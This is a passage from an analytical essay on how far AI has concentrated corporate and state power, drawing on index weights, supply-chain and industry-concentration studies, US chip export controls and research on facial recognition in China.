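Frawley attributes the rise before 2022 to software, cloud computing and digital advertising, which can serve more customers at little extra cost. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia and five tech giants now command 30% of the S&P 500*, the six largest companies first passed 20% of the index in 2020, after decades in the teens. Some of that growth may have come from AI in a broad sense, since recommendation systems and targeted advertising use machine learning. Measuring AI's effect from 2012 would include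 that part, although it is hard to separate from ordinary growth in online shopping, phones and cloud services.

### Which companies gained

The rise looks different when we break it down by company. SPDR S&P 500 ETF Trust (2023), the prospectus of a fund that tracks the index, lists the fund's ten largest holdings on 26 January 2023. iProfesional's *La dependencia de Wall Street crece* gives the three largest weights in October 2026 and an approximate total for the top ten. Both count Alphabet, Google's parent company, as two holdings because it has two classes of shares.

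| Holdings | January 2023 | October 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.5% | 8.3% | +6.9 |
| Apple and Microsoft | 11.8% | 13.2% | +1.5 |
| The other seven in the top ten | 11.6% | 17.4% | +5.9 |
| Total | 24.8% | 39% | +14.2 |

Nvidia accounts for almost half of the rise. Apple and Microsoft, the two largest companies in 2023, account for only about a tenth. Of the other seven holdings, Amazon and the two classes of Alphabet shares stayed on the list. Alphabet's combined weight rose from 3.3% to 5.9% by March 2026, according to Westmount Fundamentals, a stock-data website. The remaining four holdings in 2023 were Berkshire Hathaway, Exxon Mobil, UnitedHealth and Johnson & Johnson. By late October 2026, Meta, Tesla and the chipmakers Broadcom and Micron had replaced them, according to Hindustan Times' *Apple, Nvidia and other megacap stocks drag S&P 500 lower*.

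Whether these gains went to incumbents or newcomers depends on the starting date. At the end of 2021, Nvidia, Meta and Tesla were all among the ten largest companies. All three dropped out during 2022, and Nvidia was back by 26 January 2023. Nvidia therefore counts as an incumbent if we start in December 2021 or late January 2023, but as a newcomer if we start in December 2022.

None of the ten is a new company. Tesla was the last to join the index, in 2020, and Nvidia has been in it since 2001. AI raised some established companies above others, and Nvidia, a chip designer, gained far more than the owners of the big consumer platforms.

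Apple and Microsoft offer a rough comparison between incumbents with different exposure to AI. Microsoft's capital spending, which pays for things such as data centres, doubled in a year to $39.4 billion in a single quarter. Apple's fell to $9 billion for its whole 2026 financial year, and the company still makes much of its money from the iPhone. Yet Apple's weight in the index rose by 1.1 points between January 2023 and October 2026, while Microsoft's rose by 0.4. Microsoft should have gained more if investment in AI were the main reason that incumbents became more valuable. Two companies can't establish much, and Apple may also benefit from AI that others pay for, but the comparison is a reason not to attribute all of technology giants' gains to AI.

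Picking today's winners and tracking their past share of the market is a similar error. The Motley Fool reports that seven technology companies grew from 12.3% of the S&P 500 in 2015 to 34.3% in December 2025. They are famous as a group because they grew so much, so their share was bound to rise. A fairer test would start with the leading companies of 2015 and track their share since then.

### Investment and the spread across the supply chain

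Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) studied the world's twenty largest AI firms in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. The seven largest firms are all American and together are worth more than twice as much as the other thirteen.

| Listed AI giants' share of their home country's total | United States | South Korea | Netherlands | China |
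|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market value, end of 2025 | 30–40% | 30–40% | 30–40% | about 10% |
| Capital spending, 2024 | 21% | 26% | 4% | 1% |
| Revenue, 2024 | 11% | 12% | 4% | 2% |

The totals cover only listed companies outside finance, so they aren't shares of the whole economy. In the United States, the AI giants' share of investment is about twice their share of revenue, which suggests they are building for sales they expect later. The OECD reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, with $660 billion forecast for 2026. The earlier trend explains this spending less well than it explains a high share price, because the money buys data centres that the firms would be unlikely to have built on this scale without AI.

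Frost and colleagues also divide the industry into five layers: chips, data centres and cloud services, data tools, AI models, and applications. In the early 2000s, the listed American giants operated in two of these layers on average. They now operate in three to four on average, and some operate in all five. A firm in several layers can favour its own products, or sell a package that a specialist can't match.

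The timing favours earlier trends as the explanation, because the expansion took place over two decades. Frost and colleagues report averages for five-year periods, and the latest, 2020 to 2024, began almost three years before ChatGPT was released. However, since 2017 AI has made up a much larger share of the giants' acquisitions and investments. In the latest period, they took part in nearly 70% of deals involving makers of AI models, compared with 33% for applications and 15% for chips.

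These figures probably overstate how much AI has changed. Frost and colleagues also started with today's winners, and they counted the whole value of each firm, including Apple's phones and Tesla's cars. They used a language model to sort firms into layers based on the descriptions in the firms' annual reports, and companies have good reason to describe an old business as AI when investors are looking for AI. Still, these weaknesses don't justify dismissing the growth in investment.

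### The case for continuity

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, makes one of the clearest cases that AI extends older power. *AI and Market Concentration*, by Von Thun, Radsch and Nie, points to high barriers to entry and anticompetitive practices. A developer needs chips, cloud services, data and a way to reach customers, and incumbents own much of this. An incumbent can therefore compete with a rival while profiting from its success by renting it computers.

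The incumbents can also bundle AI with products that people already use. Von Thun, in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, gives the examples of Google's Gemini in Search and Android, Meta's Muse agent in WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft's Copilot in Office. A start-up has to persuade each customer to try its product, while Microsoft can put Copilot in front of people who already use Office. He adds that the incumbents restrict rivals' access to these platforms and buy potential challengers. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* likewise argues that the firms that became Big Tech through their control of computing, data and distribution are using the same resources to become "Big AI".

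On this account, AI is mostly the means by which incumbents turn their old power into new power. But part of von Thun's argument implies that AI also adds a new source of power. He thinks people can switch between chatbots fairly easily, but that an agent that knows their preferences and has access to their email, calendar and bank account would be much harder to leave. If he is right, agents would create a kind of dependence that search engines and online shops never did, even if the same companies benefited.

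He also accepts that the market for agents is still competitive. So his evidence shows that incumbents have the means to take it over and are trying to, but not that they have succeeded.

### The case for AI as a new cause

The rise of OpenAI and Anthropic is the best evidence that AI developers' power does not all predate AI. Neither company owned a search engine, a phone system or a social network. Anthropic, founded in 2021, was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. That is slightly more than the $1.7 trillion that The Motley Fool gives for Meta, founded in 2004, in December 2025. If distribution and data from older products decided who won, companies without either should not have become this large.

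Without AI, these two companies would have had nothing to sell, so AI easily passes the but-for test for their power. But their rise doesn't prove that AI has made power more concentrated. Two new giants give customers more choice and make the technology industry less dependent on its old leaders, which can reduce concentration within the industry. Their rise can also increase concentration in the wider economy, because a small group of firms has gained even more power relative to everyone outside the industry.

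The S&P 500 figures also miss much of this change. The index includes only listed companies, so it left out OpenAI and Anthropic as they grew. If a company of Anthropic's size joined the index, the top-ten share could jump without anyone gaining power that day.

*The AI Regime* (Moggi, 2026) explains why AI might concentrate power even if no firm had started with an advantage. Developers have mostly improved their models by adding computing power and data, which favours whoever can spend the most. A leading firm can then use the knowledge and data it has gained to build its next model. Moggi therefore attributes concentration to how the technology develops rather than to a badly functioning market.

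This theory predicts fewer leading developers over time, but so far the number has grown. The OECD calculated which models offer the best performance available at their price. The number of developers with a model in this group rose from two to eight in three years, and models usually stay in it for only a few months. The theory could still be right, because new industries often begin with many competitors and end with few. Frost and colleagues cite Beraja and Buera (2026), who find this pattern in innovative industries. But if both a rising and a falling number of firms fit the theory, testing it requires a date by which the number should start to fall.

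Some defenders of lighter regulation draw a different conclusion from AI's novelty. *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that AI is disruptive enough that regulators shouldn't mechanically apply the approach they developed for Big Tech. So people can agree that AI is a new cause and still disagree about whether it threatens or strengthens the incumbents.

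### Money and computing from the incumbents

If the newcomers depend on older giants for money and computers, their success could extend the power those giants already had. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Amazon and Google later backed Anthropic. Gambacorta and Shreeti report that big technology companies supplied 33% of the capital that AI firms raised in 2023, and nearly 67% for generative AI firms. Frost and colleagues describe OpenAI and Anthropic as leaders in models that have little presence in the chip and cloud markets and are building up computing capacity through partnerships and investment deals.

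These deals can strengthen an incumbent in two ways. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends $8 billion of it on renting that company's computers. The cloud company gets most of its money back as revenue, and it also owns part of the developer. If the developer fails, the cloud company has lost much less than $10 billion. If the developer succeeds, its older owner shares in the gain. (The figures are invented.)

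That makes the incumbents a cause of the newcomers' success, but investing in a company doesn't necessarily give them control of it. The 70% figure from Frost and colleagues counts deals rather than votes or dollars. If Microsoft had refused to back OpenAI, Amazon or Google might have backed it instead. In that case, no single incumbent's support was essential, although the newcomers probably couldn't have grown as they did if every large cloud company had refused. A developer that can bargain with three competing suppliers is in a much stronger position than one with a single supplier.

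Developers can also become less dependent on cloud companies. A listed developer can sell shares to the public instead of asking a cloud company for money, though it still needs someone's chips and data centres. A good test would be whether the developer can move to another cloud within months and keep its customers when a supplier raises its prices or ends a partnership. If it can, most of its power is its own, but if it has to accept whatever terms the supplier offers, much of that power belongs to the supplier.

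### Competition from open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it. If the leading developers' power came mainly from owning a good model, this competition should weaken them.

There is some evidence that competition among model developers has increased. According to the OECD, the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The price of a model of a given quality fell by nearly 80% over the same period. The OECD credits open-source development with lowering the cost of entry and putting pressure on incumbents' prices. Von Thun also thinks that models are becoming interchangeable for most tasks, so he expects developers to look for power elsewhere.

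But a bank that replaces a paid model with a free, open-weight one still has to buy chips or rent cloud computing, so it may only be moving its spending from the developer to Nvidia or Amazon. Developers charge for each small piece of text a model processes, and the OECD notes that agents process far more text per task than chatbots, so the total cost of using AI can rise even as the price per piece falls.

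Competition from open-weight models therefore weakens the case that AI models themselves are concentrating power, but it barely weakens the case that their inputs are. Anthropic's market value is evidence against the idea that models have become ordinary commodities. Investors wouldn't pay so much for the company if they expected a free copy to replace its product, though they may have misjudged its prospects.

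### Market value and control

A high market value reflects investors' forecast of profits, which may be wrong, and doesn't measure present power. Frawley compares the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500's value with their share of its earnings. In 2015 both were about 19%. By 2025 the ten had about 41% of the value but only about 32% of the expected earnings. The rise in their share of earnings matches 13 points of the 22-point rise in their share of value, and the other 9 depend on investors' willingness to pay more for each dollar of these companies' profits. The Federal Reserve's November 2026 report on financial stability attributes high share prices partly to enthusiasm for AI, according to Money Talks News' *AI Just Topped the Fed's List of Financial Risks*.

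Such enthusiasm can disappear in weeks. Fitzpatrick's *Does Nvidia put your pension and investments at risk?* reports that Nvidia lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value between its October 2026 peak and the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly left. Its shares rose by 31% after he returned, adding about $950 billion, according to UA.News' *Ten stocks account for 39% of S&P 500 capitalization*. AI developers needed Nvidia's chips throughout, so its power over them could not plausibly have fallen by nearly half that autumn and then largely recovered. The ten largest stocks still made up about 39% of the index in late November, so their combined share did not reveal even the change in Nvidia's value.

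A company's market value and reach can also move in opposite directions for years. Chinese technology companies have lost a lot of market value since 2020, when their government began to tighten its rules on competition and data. Frost and colleagues point out that the same companies kept expanding, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are now active across most or all layers of the AI supply chain. These companies may have lost power to the state while gaining it over customers and smaller rivals, so their fall in market value does not show that they became less powerful overall.

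A high market value can add to a company's power, since the company can use its shares to buy competitors and attract staff. But the power to deny others something they need is more direct, and the firms that have most of it aren't always the most famous. *Artificial Intelligence* gives an HHI of 4,174 for the high-speed memory that AI chips use, 8,100 for advanced chip packaging, and 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines, and it already had that monopoly before ChatGPT. AI increased the number of people who depend on ASML, as it did with Nvidia.

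Control over customers is harder to measure. Useful evidence would include how many people change their AI agent in a year, how many use the one that came with their phone, and whether users stay when the price goes up. For most of the agents that von Thun describes, such data would cover only a few months.

There is the least evidence about control over rules. The OECD warns that dominant firms could shape regulation through lobbying, but it doesn't measure this influence, and large companies lobbied governments long before they built AI. The evidence can also be ambiguous, as Huang's return shows. Fitzpatrick reports that President Trump intervened with Nvidia's board to have Huang reinstated after the fall in Nvidia's shares caused alarm about the economy. This could mean that Nvidia had become so important that a president had to come to its aid, or that even the company at the centre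 of the AI boom couldn't choose its own chief executive without the president's involvement.

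## Whether using AI makes industries more concentrated

Most firms that use AI, such as banks, retailers and manufacturers, buy it or hire people to adapt it, and this could change which of them grow. If AI helps the largest firms in an industry grow faster than their rivals, it concentrates power in that industry. But large firms also tend to adopt new technology first. If they were already gaining on their rivals before they adopted AI, their later growth may be a continuation of that trend rather than an effect of AI.

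### Early adopters grew faster

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, tried to separate these explanations by studying listed American companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018. Because there are no comprehensive data on what firms spend on AI, they counted the employees who work on it, using 535 million people's job histories and 180 million job advertisements. They identified AI skills by measuring what share of the advertisements asking for each skill also mention a core AI term such as "machine learning". That share is 90% for the programming tool TensorFlow and 0.3% for Microsoft Office.

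AI workers made up only 0.04% of listed firms' employees in 2007 and 0.29% in 2018, and at least half of the firms did not increase their share of AI workers between 2010 and 2018. Firms that were already large, or had a lot of cash, increased it the most.

The main comparison covers 1,052 firms. Where the share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more (roughly a firm's typical distance from the average), sales grew by about 20% more over the eight years, employment by 18% and market value by 22%. The extra sales growth was about 20% among the largest third of firms, 18% among the middle third and zero among the smallest third. Because employment grew about as fast as sales, AI doesn't seem to have helped these firms by replacing workers. They registered more trademarks and product patents but didn't become more productive, which suggests that they grew by selling new products.

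Babina and colleagues checked whether growth had come first, since a firm with rising sales can afford to hire specialists. Firms that hired AI workers hadn't been growing faster beforehand, and their sales rose only two or three years later. The results also held when the researchers adjusted for spending on robots and other information technology in the same years.

Something else, such as new demand for a firm's products, could still have caused both the hiring and the growth. To deal with this, the study used an instrumental variable, something that changes how much AI a firm adopts but affects its growth in no other way. The instrument is how many of a firm's technical staff in 2010 came from universities that were already strong in AI research. AI specialists were scarce in the 2010s, and firms with these ties could recruit them more easily. The AI hiring that came from these ties also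 predicted growth. With all adjustments, a one-standard-deviation larger rise went with about 32% more sales, which isn't significantly different from the simpler estimate of 20%.

This is good evidence, but not proof, that AI helped large firms grow. Graduates of these universities may have brought other skills that became valuable after 2010. Babina and colleagues adjust for ties to the ten top-ranked universities and to universities strong in computer science generally, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

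The evidence on concentration is weaker. Large firms can grow with AI without making their industry more concentrated, for example if the second-largest firm is catching up with the leader. Across 275 industries, those where the share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more tended to see the top firm's share of sales rise by 1.4 percentage points more, and the HHI by about 120 points more on its 10,000-point scale. Both estimates are significant only at the 10% level, and neither uses the university instrument. Babina and colleagues caution that industries that invest in AI may differ in other ways, so AI didn't necessarily cause these increases.

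Concentration can also raise the measure of AI used here, an industry's share of AI workers, even if no firm changes how it uses AI. Suppose AI workers are 1% of the largest firm's staff and its rivals have none. If that firm grows from 30% to 50% of the industry's workforce, the industry's share of AI workers rises from 0.3% to 0.5%.

### The association disappeared after 2019

*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) repeats the industry comparison and extends it to 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco published the paper as an incomplete draft in August 2026. It measures AI adoption by the share of a firm's job advertisements that ask for AI skills. It calculates each firm's change, then averages the changes within industries, which avoids most of the arithmetic problem. The table shows the changes associated with a one-standard-deviation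 larger rise in AI advertisements, in industries with at least five listed firms.

| Extra change in the industry | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top firm's share of sales | 8.1 points | 0.1 points (not significant) |
| HHI | about 30% | about 0.6% (not significant) |
| Ratio of price to marginal cost (markup) | about 5% | about 4% |
| Number of industries | 88 | 86 |

The later result for market share is precise enough to rule out anything close to 8.1 points. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2.5 to 2.7 points. Firooz and colleagues stress that all these figures are correlations and may not reflect causal effects.

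The size of the earlier association is uncertain. Firooz and colleagues' estimate of 8.1 points is almost six times the 1.4 points that Babina and colleagues found for the same eight years. The two studies measure AI differently and include different industries, and a standard deviation isn't the same amount of AI in both. When Firooz and colleagues included industries with fewer than five listed firms, for a total of 170 industries in the early period and 160 in the later one, their early estimate fell to 5.6 points. Their later estimate became −1.8 and was still not significant. Both studies also calculate these shares among listed firms only, so if one of an industry's five listed firms goes private, the top firm's share rises even if no customers switch firms.

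The result for markups also depends on the sample. With all industries included, AI hiring had no association with markups before 2018 but a positive association of about 3.5% after 2019. The evidence linking AI adoption to higher markups is therefore stronger for recent years, when adoption was no longer associated with higher concentration. Large firms may be keeping more of each sale without taking sales from their rivals. A higher markup doesn't necessarily mean that customers are paying more, as in the earlier example of a product whose cost falls from $10 to $8.

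The association may have disappeared for a simpler reason, which is that job advertisements may have become a worse measure of AI adoption. In 2015 a retailer that wanted AI usually had to hire people who could build it. By 2025 it could subscribe to a chatbot or an agent without advertising for any AI specialists. Noise in a measure pulls an association towards zero. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same measure still predicted markups.

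### A model in which concentration rises and then falls

Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model of an economy in which firms differ in productivity. More productive firms are larger and can charge higher markups. Each firm can pay a fixed cost to start using AI, and does so if the extra profit exceeds that cost.

Suppose AI costs $1 million to set up and cuts a firm's running costs by 5%. A chain with running costs of $100 million would save $5 million, so it adopts AI, lowers its prices and gains market share. A small competitor with running costs of $10 million would save only $500,000, so it doesn't adopt AI.

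Then AI improves and cuts costs by 12%. The chain now saves $12 million and can grow further, which raises concentration. But the small firm would now save $1.2 million, more than the set-up cost, so it adopts AI too and wins customers back, which lowers concentration. The first effect is larger when few firms use AI, and the second becomes larger once AI is cheap enough for many smaller firms.

Firooz and colleagues chose values that make the model resemble the American economy. In the model, concentration, measured as the share of sales going to the largest 10% of firms, peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. A Census Bureau survey found that about 18% of American businesses were using it between November 2025 and January 2026. The researchers therefore predict that concentration is likely to fall as AI spreads further.

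Concentration follows the same path if the set-up cost falls instead, but the average markup doesn't. A lower set-up cost does little for firms that already use AI. It first leads other large firms to adopt AI, which raises the average markup, and later small firms with low markups, which reduces it. Better or cheaper AI keeps cutting users' costs, so the average markup keeps rising. Because AI adoption has been associated with higher markups throughout, Firooz and colleagues infer that AI has spread mainly because it became better or cheaper.

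The forecast has little margin for error. The paper tries to match its model to the 18% adoption rate, but the model produces 15.2%, which puts its economy almost exactly at the peak. The measured adoption rate also depends on who answers the survey. In a poll of senior executives in four countries, which the paper also cites, about 70% of firms were using AI. Fitting the model to that figure could move the peak, so 15% isn't a threshold that applies to every industry.

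The timing also fits the model poorly. The association vanished in the 2019 to 2025 period. Adoption has risen quickly, so it was probably below 15% for much of that time, and in that range the model predicts that more AI raises concentration, although only slightly near the peak.

Several assumptions help produce the eventual fall:

- **The total number of firms that make goods and services is fixed.** Small firms can wait until AI becomes cheap. In a real industry, some would close or sell themselves to a larger rival first.
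- **The model has no history.** It compares economies with different levels of AI and doesn't follow one economy over time, so early adopters can't build a lead that lasts.
- **Every firm can buy the same AI at the same price.** New AI suppliers can enter the market, and none can refuse to serve a customer or offer a large one better terms.
- **Larger firms pay more to set up AI.** The fixed cost rises with a firm's productivity, which limits their advantage.

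In the main version, Firooz and colleagues assume that a firm's own data don't improve its AI, which might favour small firms. When they let firms use their own data, which gives large firms an advantage, concentration still rose and then fell.

The model also implies that introducing a small tax on the revenue of firms that use AI would raise concentration, because it would discourage smaller firms from adopting AI. A subsidy of about 3% would lower concentration but raise the average markup. Someone who wanted to reduce large firms' power would have to decide whether concentration or markups mattered more.

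### Cheaper computing and better data processing

AI may also have opposite effects because it combines several technologies. In *Is it AI or data that drives firm market power?*, Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026) studied data from 2000 to 2023 around two events. The first was the 2006 launch of Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power. The second was the 2017 appearance of the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models.

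In their theory, cheaper computing most helps firms with a lot of raw data and little computing power, because it lets them use the data they have collected. Better ways of processing data help firms that lack computing power, because those firms then need less of it to learn the same things. The results fit this theory. Cheaper computing favoured data-rich firms and raised concentration, while the transformer helped smaller firms and lowered it. If this is right, a single estimate of "AI's effect" could be close to zero because the two effects cancel out.

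The start date matters here too. Amazon's service launched six years before deep learning took off, so anyone who dates AI from 2012 would count the 2006 result as part of the earlier trend.

Evidence from China separates the effects of cloud computing and AI more directly. *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration* (Lu, Phillips and Yang, 2025) compares 89 industries before and after a sharp fall in the price of online computing in 2013, when foreign providers such as Amazon and Microsoft entered the Chinese market and new domestic ones appeared. It uses each industry's exposure to cloud computing and to AI in 2012. Concentration fell in industries that relied more on cloud computing and rose in those more exposed to AI.

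Their data on firms that opened and closed suggest why. Where exposure to cloud computing was one standard deviation higher, 13–25% more new firms opened. Exposure to AI had no clear effect on new firms, but it made existing ones 6–7% less likely to close on average. Medium and large firms became less likely to close, while small firms became more likely to. The American model rules out effects like these because it fixes the number of firms.

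Mihet and colleagues link cheaper computing to higher concentration, whereas in China cloud computing lowered it. Both results can be true. A small shop that rents its accounting software no longer needs to buy servers, which makes it easier to compete. A large insurer can rent the same computers to analyse millions of old claims, records that no new competitor has.

But the Chinese measure of AI is questionable. Lu and colleagues counted firms whose registered business descriptions contained words such as "machine learning", "intelligence" or "automation". Many of the industries with high AI exposure and low cloud exposure were in manufacturing, where "automation" in 2012 could easily have meant ordinary industrial machinery. The Chinese government also began promoting both AI and cloud computing in 2013, so the fall in price may not explain the whole change.

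### Separating AI from earlier information technology

Earlier information technology could have produced the American pattern without AI. Suppose a retailer spent the 2000s building databases and software to manage its stock. These systems let it open new shops cheaply, so its market share kept rising after 2010. Building them also left it with the data and engineers it needed to start using AI. Its industry would then show both more AI hiring and rising concentration, but the older systems would have caused both. This is plausible because the long-run rise in corporate concentration was strongest in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology.

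Babina and colleagues adjust for other technology that firms bought in the same years, but not for any delayed effects of technology that firms bought before 2010. Their comparison of industries adjusts only for the broad sector and for sales, employment and wages in 2010, not for other technology.

The invented figures below show how much this could matter. They give the average rise in the top firm's market share in 40 industries.

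| | Little AI | Much AI |
|---|---|---|
| Little earlier technology | 1 point (16 industries) | 2 points (4 industries) |
| Much earlier technology | 6 points (4 industries) | 7 points (16 industries) |

Concentration rose by an average of 6 points in industries that use a lot of AI and 2 points in those that use little, a difference of 4 points. Among industries with similar earlier technology, AI adds only 1 point. The older systems account for the other 3.

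A real test would estimate both effects together:

ΔCⱼ = α + βAIⱼ + θITⱼ + εⱼ

ΔCⱼ is the change in concentration in industry j, AIⱼ is its rise in AI adoption, and ITⱼ is the information technology it had built up before AI arrived. α is the change expected when both are zero, and εⱼ is whatever the equation doesn't explain. β is the association between the rise in AI adoption and the change in concentration among industries with the same earlier technology. The estimate of β depends on the eight industries in the table where the two technologies don't go together, so a real study needs enough industries like these. In Lu and colleagues' study, industries' exposures to cloud computing and AI had a correlation of only 0.39, which left room to separate the two.

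Researchers should also check whether AI hiring between 2010 and 2018 "predicts" the earlier change in concentration, between 2000 and 2008. AI can't have caused that change, so an association of similar size would point to older technology or something else these industries had in common. If concentration instead began to rise two or three years after AI hiring did, as sales did in the firms Babina and colleagues studied, AI would be a better explanation. Applying their university instrument to whole industries would strengthen the test, as long as the test also adjusted for earlier technology.

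The same test could help explain why the association disappeared. If older systems had given large firms most of their advantage by 2019, AI hiring would have stopped predicting concentration even if AI had never affected concentration. In that case, adjusting for earlier technology should remove most of the 8.1-point association from 2010 to 2018. If the association survived the adjustment and then faded as smaller firms adopted AI, that would support Firooz and colleagues' model.

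## How much of AI-developing states' power comes from AI

States can gain power from AI over other states or over their own citizens. Researchers can find out fairly easily which states have AI chips, but the leading countries were rich and technologically advanced long before they bought any. Researchers have also run studies designed to estimate AI's causal effect on rulers' power over citizens, though mostly on surveillance systems older than chatbots.

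### Shares of computing, models and chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. An earlier count of known AI supercomputers, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the United States' share of total performance at about 75% and China's at 15%. The Chinese figures are less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats similar data on China as minimums because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing.

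The two countries also account for nearly all the estimated computing used to train the frontier models in Epoch's database, according to a chart by Poleg. But TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost every leading AI chip, while American companies design most of them, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

We can judge how much of the American lead comes from AI by comparing it with advantages the two countries already had. The cloud figure below is the OECD's estimate for the three largest providers, all American. The other earlier figures are approximate.

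| Share of the world total | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Economic output, 2022 | about 25% | about 18% |
| Chip sales, by home country of the company, 2022 | about 50% | under 10% |
| Cloud computing, by home country of the company, 2023 | at least 74% | at most 26% |
| AI computing acquired since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% |

The United States has about 72% of AI computing. If AI computing had followed economic output, the US share would be about 25%, leaving 47 percentage points to be explained by something else. The unexplained part falls to 22 points if the baseline is chip sales, and to zero if it is the cloud market.

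Cloud computing is the most sensible baseline because most of the firms that buy AI chips in bulk already ran large data centres. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The comparison is rough because an American company's data centre in Ireland counts as American in the cloud figure but as Irish in the figure for AI computing. Published research would have been a much worse baseline, since Chinese institutions were already producing more AI papers than American ones.

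AI doesn't seem to have given the United States a much larger share of computing than we would have expected from its cloud companies, but it did change the ranking of other rich countries. Germany, Japan and France used to lead in high-performance computing, but Epoch AI finds that they now have only marginal roles in AI clusters. Epoch attributes this mainly to the growing dominance of large technology companies, most of which are American, so countries with excellent public supercomputers but no giant cloud company fell behind.

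The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so China's share doesn't depend only on what Chinese firms wanted to buy. Part of the American lead therefore comes from American policy, and the means of carrying out that policy are older than modern AI.

### Chokepoints from before modern AI

*Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the best-known account of this kind of leverage. As networks grow, a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic, because newcomers gain most by joining the hubs that others already use. A new bank, for example, gains most by joining the payment system that other banks use. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions capable of using that authority, can collect information from what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut off its adversaries (the "chokepoint effect").

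One of their cases is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries the messages banks use to transfer money. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. The United States did not need AI to obtain the records or to press SWIFT to disconnect the banks.

Chips fit this theory less neatly because they are physical goods. *Technology and Economic Statecraft* proposes that a chokepoint in goods is control over an input that the work can't continue without. By this definition, a supplier can have great leverage without being at the centre of a busy network. *Weaponizing Interdependence & Global Value Chains* examines two inputs that the US government has tried to use against the Chinese company Huawei: chip-design software and chipmaking equipment. TSMC's factories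 are in Taiwan, but they depend on American versions of both, so the United States can tell TSMC which customers to refuse.

The dates are the best evidence that this power predates generative AI. The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, and in 2020 it barred foreign factories that use American technology from making Huawei's chips without a licence. That dispute was mainly about telephone networks. In October 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT came out, the US government extended its controls to advanced AI chips for China as a whole. Officials were already thinking about AI by then, so AI was much of the reason for the 2022 rules, but it did not give the United States the ability to impose them.

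The effect of the controls is harder to estimate. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. But these figures don't show how Huawei would have done without the controls. It would have had access to better factories, but it would also have had to compete with Nvidia for Chinese customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei became China's leading source of AI computing power after tighter American rules interrupted Nvidia's official exports. The controls seem to have both held back Huawei's production and protected its home market.

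Smuggling also weakens the controls. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The smuggling estimate excludes computing power that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres, a practice American rules generally allow. Renting leaves these customers dependent on suppliers that a foreign government could order to disconnect them.

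AI's main effect has been to make losing access to chips more damaging. In 2019, a ban on chip sales threatened Huawei's phones and network equipment. The same ban now affects a technology that both governments consider essential to their economies and armed forces. This increase in American leverage, like much of Nvidia's gain, required both the older advantage and the new demand.

But if power means securing outcomes against resistance, slowing a rival's AI is only part of it. According to War on the Rocks, the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi produced no concrete framework for tariffs or export controls. The United States has meanwhile relaxed its own rules somewhat. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a policy that allows exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China if they won't reduce the supply for American customers. None of this suggests that the controls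 have made China give up a policy it cared about.

The article in War on the Rocks makes a larger claim about the supply chain, that China's dependence on it helps deter a war. Epoch's estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply supports the claim that China is dependent. It can't show that this dependence helps deter a war, since China might have other reasons not to start one.

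### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* is still the strongest evidence that AI increases a ruler's power over citizens. Beraja and colleagues combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts, including 28,023 between facial-recognition firms and police or other security agencies.

Simply comparing protests in cities with more and less AI would give the wrong answer. Police buy AI where people protest, and unrest in one quarter of the year makes unrest in the next more likely. Cities with a lot of facial recognition could therefore have more protests than other cities even if the technology was suppressing protests.

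The researchers first found that when unrest in a city was one standard deviation higher, security agencies there bought about 0.20 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter. Purchases had been only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police were mostly responding to events rather than anticipating them. To rule out other local changes as the cause, the researchers also looked only at the unrest that the weather could predict. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people gather, but is otherwise unlikely to affect whether police buy AI. This method gave a larger estimate, between 0.35 and 0.38.

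Measuring AI's effect on unrest required using the weather again. In an invented example, two cities normally have 10 protests a quarter. In a quarter when the weather favours protest, the city without AI has 14 and the city with AI has 13. The weather added four protests in the first city and three in the second, so AI appears to have reduced the weather's effect by 25%. The cities don't need to start with the same amount of unrest, because the method compares how each responds to a shock that nobody chose.

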